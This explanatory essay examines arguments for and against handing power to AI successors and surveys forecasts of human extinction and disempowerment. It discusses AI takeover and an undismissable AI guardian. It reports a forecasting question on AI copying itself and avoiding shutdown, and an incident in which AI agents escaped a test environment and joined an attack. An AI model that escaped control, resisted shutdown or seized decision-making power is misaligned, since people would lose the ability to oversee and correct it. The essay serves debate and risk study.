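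Anyone who would accept only a worthy successor has a strong reason to oppose an unworthy one, and so needs a way to tell them apart before giving up control. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group, who reject AI successors but want posthuman versions of themselves to replace our species. People who want to upload their minds to computers may see this as survival, but those who want to stay biological may see it as another kind of replacement.

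### Three premises and how to deny them

Together, these views suggest an argument with three premises:

1. AI systems could have minds that matter morally as much as human minds do.
2. Neither minds nor values matter more because they are human.
3. If power changes hands through consent and trade, the new holders are entitled to it.

If all three are true, AI systems could come to hold nearly all power without wronging anyone, and the future could be as good as one that people controlled. The argument covers only a peaceful change, so it would not justify an AI takeover.

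The first premise is uncertain because nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with the features that leading theories link to consciousness. They found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Some scientists think consciousness needs a living body, in which case even a perfect imitation of a person might feel nothing. Asking the systems doesn't help much, because they learned from human writing about feelings and companies can train them to claim or deny having any.

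Someone who is 80% sure that AI successors would be conscious accepts a 20% chance of a universe in which nobody enjoys anything. Some philosophers think that having goals is enough for a mind to matter, even without experience. On that view, such a universe would not be worthless, though many people would think it had lost what they cared about most.

If AI systems do matter morally, permanent human control could be a grave wrong. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter favours handing decisions to philosophically reflective AI systems. Some worry that this would disenfranchise people, but the contributor argues that keeping humans in charge could deny a say to far more minds, since most future minds may be digital. The contributor suggests giving AI systems basic political rights.

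It would be hard to give every mind an equal vote if anyone could copy digital minds. If there were eight billion people and 800 billion digital minds, people would have about 1% of the vote, and a company could win an election by making more copies of its supporters. But AI systems could have other rights, such as protection from cruelty, without each having a vote.

Many people would accept part of the second premise, since an alien that felt pain would matter even though it wasn't human. But the philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who decided that the world would be better off without us. He thought the only question left for a human would be "Which side are you on?" Critics reply that racists appeal to loyalty too. A defender of Williams can answer that loyalty may justify protecting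 yourself without justifying cruelty to others.

People can also accept the premise and still object to what particular successors value. A woman who would hate to see music disappear need not think that music is valuable because humans make it. She could welcome successors who loved music and oppose those who cared only about solving equations.

The third premise is plausible for ordinary deals. Suppose 1,000 families own a valley, and 900 sell their land to AI businesses at a good price. The other 100 can no longer keep the school open or win a local vote. Few people think those families should have been able to forbid their neighbours to sell, though the outcome may be sad for them. It would be different if the sales also abolished local elections forever. People don't usually think private contracts can settle who governs a country, and later generations would have to live under an arrangement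 they never had a chance to refuse.

So far, almost nobody has agreed to such a change. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, says that people who expect human primacy to end mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid. People can't consent to a plan they haven't heard about. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that companies ask the public how to adjust AI, but a legitimate process would start by asking whether to build it.

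Successionists can reply that nobody voted for the printing press or the steam engine either, and that a rule requiring everyone's consent would have stopped nearly all progress. But people could still pass laws about both after they arrived. Giving up control permanently would remove that option, which is a reason to ask for much broader consent.

### Between total control and surrender

People can reject successionism without believing that humans must control every future mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this middle position in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He takes the danger from AI seriously but distrusts the wish to control everything that comes after us. If any difference in values made a successor dangerous, people would have to fear one another too, since no two want exactly the same things. Each might then feel entitled to seize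 control before someone else did.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that strangers will be gentle. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild bears in Alaska, loved them and was eaten by one. He suggests drawing more on the norms that let people with different values live together, such as those that allow neighbours to worship different gods but not to burn down each other's houses. By that standard, people could defend themselves against AI systems that would kill or rob them, while tolerating those that merely wanted a different life.

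This answers Hanson quite well, because it explains how someone can fear AI without hating difference. It is less helpful for deciding what to do once one side is much stronger. People have kept such norms partly because neighbours could retaliate or call the police, but AI systems that no longer needed people might have no reason beyond conviction to keep these norms.

### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a psychological explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). People who work on AI may believe that it could end humanity and also want to think of themselves as good, which is painful. An ideology that presents replacement as noble or inevitable relieves the pain, so Kulveit expects such ideas to spread whether or not they are true.

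In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. He told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Accepting this outcome as inevitable may have spared him from asking whether he should stop building AI, though he may also simply have thought his forecast was correct.

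An explanation of why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Fear of AI also spreads for reasons unrelated to whether it is justified, since frightening stories attract attention. Kulveit's account is a good reason to check arguments for succession carefully when they come from people who would otherwise be troubled by their own work, but critics still need to address the premises.

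### A kind ruler that nobody can dismiss

The pessimists' view is hardest to defend in the case of an AI guardian that treats everyone well. Suppose it ends poverty and war, cures most diseases, and lets people live, worship and raise children as they like. It listens to their complaints and usually acts on them. But it makes the final decisions about laws and weapons, and people can't remove it.

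Alexander considers whether an AI system that obeyed no single person might be safer, because he fears a coup by a ruler who no longer needs human workers or soldiers. Defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt, since a would-be dictator would need to succeed only once. He describes the state as a service provider, and says that if robot legislators did a better job than human ones, people should automate lawmaking as they would rubbish collection.

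The people in this example, though, can't dismiss their guardian the way a city can dismiss its rubbish collectors. Moral theories differ on how much that matters.

| Arrangement | Welfare | Autonomy | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian that seized power and that nobody can dismiss | Good if it stays kind and competent | Bad | Bad on most theories |
| Guardian that voters approved but can't dismiss | The same | Bad for anyone who later changes their mind | Stronger at first, weaker for later generations |
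| Guardian that voters can dismiss every ten years | Good, and mistakes are easier to correct | Good if people can still govern themselves | Good |
| Elected human government that makes more mistakes | Worse | Good | Good |

Theories based on welfare judge the AI guardian by how well people live under it. If people are happier and healthier than they would be under any human government, these theories imply that losing control is worth it. A theory that counts getting what you want as part of welfare would also count a loss for people who want to govern themselves, but that loss might be small compared with the benefit of ending cancer.

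Under these theories, it is still better to be able to dismiss the guardian if nobody is sure that it will stay kind. Suppose life is worth 80 points a year under human government, 100 under a good guardian and nothing under a bad one, and there is a 25% chance that the guardian turns out to be bad. If people can't remove it, they can expect 75 points a year, so they should keep human government. If they can remove a bad guardian after ten years and return to human government, they can expect an average of about 95 points a year over 1,000 years.

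A would-be dictator could use the right to dismiss the guardian to clear the way for a coup. Requiring a large majority in several separate votes would reduce that danger. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that human institutions could also continue to exist formally but lose the competence to govern without the guardian. Voters might then keep a bad guardian because they feared the alternative more.

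Theories based on autonomy distinguish between running your own life and helping to run society. The guardian leaves people free to run their own lives. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that most people already have no real say in political decisions. One estimate partly supports this, putting an average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about one in 60 million. A citizen might hardly notice losing so little influence.

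But voters can still remove a government together, even though almost none could alone. Under the guardian, they would lose that shared power, and all their private freedom would depend on its goodwill. On Pettit's view of freedom, this is domination however kind the guardian is. Parents have similar power over small children, but good parents prepare their children to live without them.

Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate, meaning that it has the right to rule, if people do what they have reason to do more successfully by following it than by deciding for themselves. A wise AI guardian might meet that condition better than any parliament. Raz made an exception for matters on which it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well, and people could claim that the direction of their society is one of them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund asks,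 "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and more directly rejects the idea that wisdom alone gives anyone the right to rule.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position in November 2026, after Axios reported that many people at the company thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In a reply quoted in *Being Against Handoverism*, he called governance by AI a terrible idea. He compared it to autocracy, whose defenders have long promised better decisions, and said people should never trade self-determination for efficiency.

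Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover too but thinks its critics have nothing better to offer once superintelligence exists. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build it. If he is right, a guardian might be better than a dictator with an AI army but worse than waiting. People who could still wait would have little reason to accept a ruler they could never dismiss, and voters could at least refuse to make the arrangement permanent before they had lived under it.

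## What forecasters and researchers expect

People who agree about whether a kind AI ruler would be acceptable can still disagree about whether anything like it will exist. Researchers and forecasters have estimated the likelihood of many kinds of AI catastrophe, but few surveys include a separate question about a future in which people survive but lose control.

### Two groups that couldn't persuade each other

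In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups of 11 who took part, one sceptical and one concerned. The sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. All 11 had previously put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

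For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the project, the concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, not to the sceptics' arguments.

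Both groups could summarise the opposing case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

One reader of the Institute's summary commented that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no historical examples to use. Another agreed, but replied that a long argument that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably not good enough. Both points also apply to gradual disempowerment, since no society has ever stopped needing people.

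The 20% and 0.12% forecasts cover only extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left humanity with fewer than a million people or an economy about a hundredth of today's size. They are not forecasts of disempowerment, since a comfortable country whose people had lost control would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% because they had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing extinction.

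### What kinds of harm they expected

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over the next 1,000 years: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and very low well-being. The concerned group's median implied a 40% chance of at least one of these, and the sceptics' median implied a 30% chance.

The participants forecast each kind of harm separately only up to 2100. In this table, the figures for extinction and low well-being are sums of the medians for narrower questions, so the rows don't add up exactly.

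| AI causes this by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 15.5% | under 0.1% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, without either | 3% | 6.5% |
| Any of these | 35% | 7.6% |

The sceptics thought a miserable future for survivors was about twice as likely as the concerned group did, and this made up most of the harm the sceptics expected this century. They thought deliberate misuse, such as a worldwide surveillance state, was a more likely cause than accidents or AI systems with the wrong goals.

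The sceptics expected most of the danger to come after the 21st century. Their median was 12% for the 22nd century and 20% for the eight centuries after that, compared with 3% and 1% in the concerned group. Nobody forecast the kinds of harm separately for those periods, so the 1,000-year totals could reflect mostly deaths or mostly misery. The totals are also rough, since the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than the 30% total. Medians of separate answers need not add up.

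Low well-being is a poor measure of lost influence. The study measured well-being by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, and "very low" meant that the median country scored below 4. (Bolivia was the median country in 2020–2022, with 5.7.) People who had no power but were content could score above 8, which would place them in the best outcome on the list. The concerned group gave that outcome a 38% chance, and the sceptics gave it 13.5%.

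### When AI might displace people

One question asked participants for the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

The groups largely agreed about the technology itself. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics expected people to stay in charge long afterwards, because some important tasks might still need a person, as with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. They also thought societies might decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics put the chance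 of this at about 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%.

Some sceptics thought AI would remain a tool, or that institutions and other AI systems would keep it under control. Others imagined a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers, or people and AI gradually merging, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the study's questions.

Displacement and harm are clearly separate in these forecasts. Someone who held both of the concerned group's median views would see a 50% chance of displacement by 2045 and a 35% chance of at least one of the listed harms by 2100. That implies at least a 15% chance that AI displaces people without causing any of those harms this century. Some participants said they didn't necessarily see displacement as bad.

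Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Their question is therefore a poor measure of whether forecasters expect a catastrophe, but it can measure whether they expect people to lose influence, without assuming that people would mind. The definition still requires an extreme loss, because people could lose most of their influence long before they were as powerless as other species are now.

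### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. Its *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

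AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers to the combined question.

Neither survey can show how many researchers expect disempowerment without extinction. Two researchers could both answer 10% even if one gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%, while the other gives the reverse. The wording may also exclude some of what pessimists worry about. A researcher who expects people to live well without influence might not call that "severe", and so might answer 0% while thinking that outcome almost certain.

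In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building AI that made human labour obsolete, but only a 20% chance that most people would die in that time.

| What goes wrong | Most people die | Most people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% |
| Something else | 9% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% |

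More than half of Christiano's 46% covers futures in which most people survive. The 15% covers mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of rapid change. Christiano warned that the numbers were very imprecise and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

People who quote Christiano often drop the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes his 46% in a list of extinction estimates, though it adds that definitions of "doom" vary. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported this as support for a warning about extinction from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause extinction within a decade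 at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano may well fear extinction too, but people could lose control permanently and still survive.

### Who answers and how researchers ask

Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied, and half of those who answered the combined question said 10% or more. Among everyone contacted, the share who would say 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the others would, to about 95%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share depends heavily on whether those who replied are typical.

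AI Impacts tried to limit this problem in 2023 by offering payment and revealing little about the survey's content in the invitation. The researcher who has led the surveys since 2016 argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the method seems weaker than it is because people have misunderstood it. The precautions probably helped, since people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of about 50% when they answered a version of the same question beforehand, three times the researchers' mean. Most of them presumably came because they were already worried about the subject, but the organisers had also changed the wording and answer format, which may explain part of the difference.

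Small changes in wording also affect researchers' answers. IFLScience quotes the finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment above 10%, depending on the version of the question. One version asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, twice that of the general question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Perhaps mentioning loss of control reminded respondents of a danger they had otherwise overlooked.

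The rise in the median from 5% to 10% between the two surveys is hard to interpret. Many people answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 51 out of 100 people say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two of them switch from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. The later answers also don't reflect developments in AI since December 2024.

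The researchers' estimates also vary widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the latest survey gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That is strong evidence of unease, but they could favour a slowdown because they fear extinction, unemployment, war or a gradual loss of control.

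### What the 2026 panel and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

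None of the published questions from that round concerns the loss of human control. The closest is about how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them if AI progresses rapidly. Those who gave higher figures argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. These are serious forecasts of people losing political influence, but mainly to their rulers. The question would not count a country that is still rated a democracy but whose elected leaders follow whatever their AI systems advise.

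The panel's results are also easy to misread. For an earlier report, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different, because a forecaster who was certain that AI would progress slowly could still expect 23% of the panel to say it had progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers objected.

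One public poll had separate questions on loss of control and extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In it, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity. So at least 10% of respondents thought that people would probably lose control of AI but did not say that it would probably destroy humanity.

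But "somewhat likely" may mean much less than it seems to. When members of the public on the Institute's panel were asked for numbers, they gave a median chance of 35% that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave 62%. The two surveys' samples and time limits differ, but it would be odd to think human extinction more likely than a disaster that kills 50 people. Many of those who told YouGov that extinction was likely may have been expressing worry more than making a forecast.

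### Forecasts that nobody can score

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the probabilities AI researchers give for human extinction. She is right that they are not measurements, and a figure such as 10% can sound more scientific than it is. But the lack of data counts against very low figures too. Numbers also make it easier to notice that one person who calls the risk "real" means 1% and another means 50%.

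Forecasts of a single catastrophe by 2100 can't build up a record that others can check, as daily rain forecasts do. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. A century without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the lower forecasts, because even a 20% risk usually doesn't come about. Suppose an observer in 2023 thought the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% equally likely to be the right figure. If no catastrophe happened by 2100, the observer's confidence in the sceptics' figure should rise only from 50% to about 56%.

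Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked the two groups to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. The best question was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

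The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory. Smartmania describes a possible example from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who held the sceptics' position in 2023 should probably be more worried now, although an attack on one company falls well short of the three abilities in the question.

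People also change their forecasts when they think for longer. The concerned group considered what would follow if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, they thought such disasters would signal much greater danger. When they spent about an hour on a version of it, the median participant thought the disasters would signal lower risk, perhaps because they would alarm governments into acting. Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe after such disasters ranged from 6% to 90%.

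Shorter-term forecasts give some idea of who has judged the technology better. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, earlier than both groups expected but closer to the experts' forecast. This is a reason to give less weight to sceptics whose argument depends on slow technical progress. But the 2023 sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, and disagreed with the concerned group mainly about what it would do to people.

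Forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect people to act to reduce the risk. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. A reader of Hanania's essay suggests that optimistic experts may also be predicting that regulation will prevent a disaster. Such forecasts would lose their basis if governments cited them as a reason to do nothing.

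Forecasts of disempowerment would be even harder to score than forecasts of extinction, because people could disagree about whether it had happened, especially if elections continued. Forecasters could instead predict the measures of human influence that researchers have proposed, such as AI's share of national income, since these predictions can be checked within a few years.
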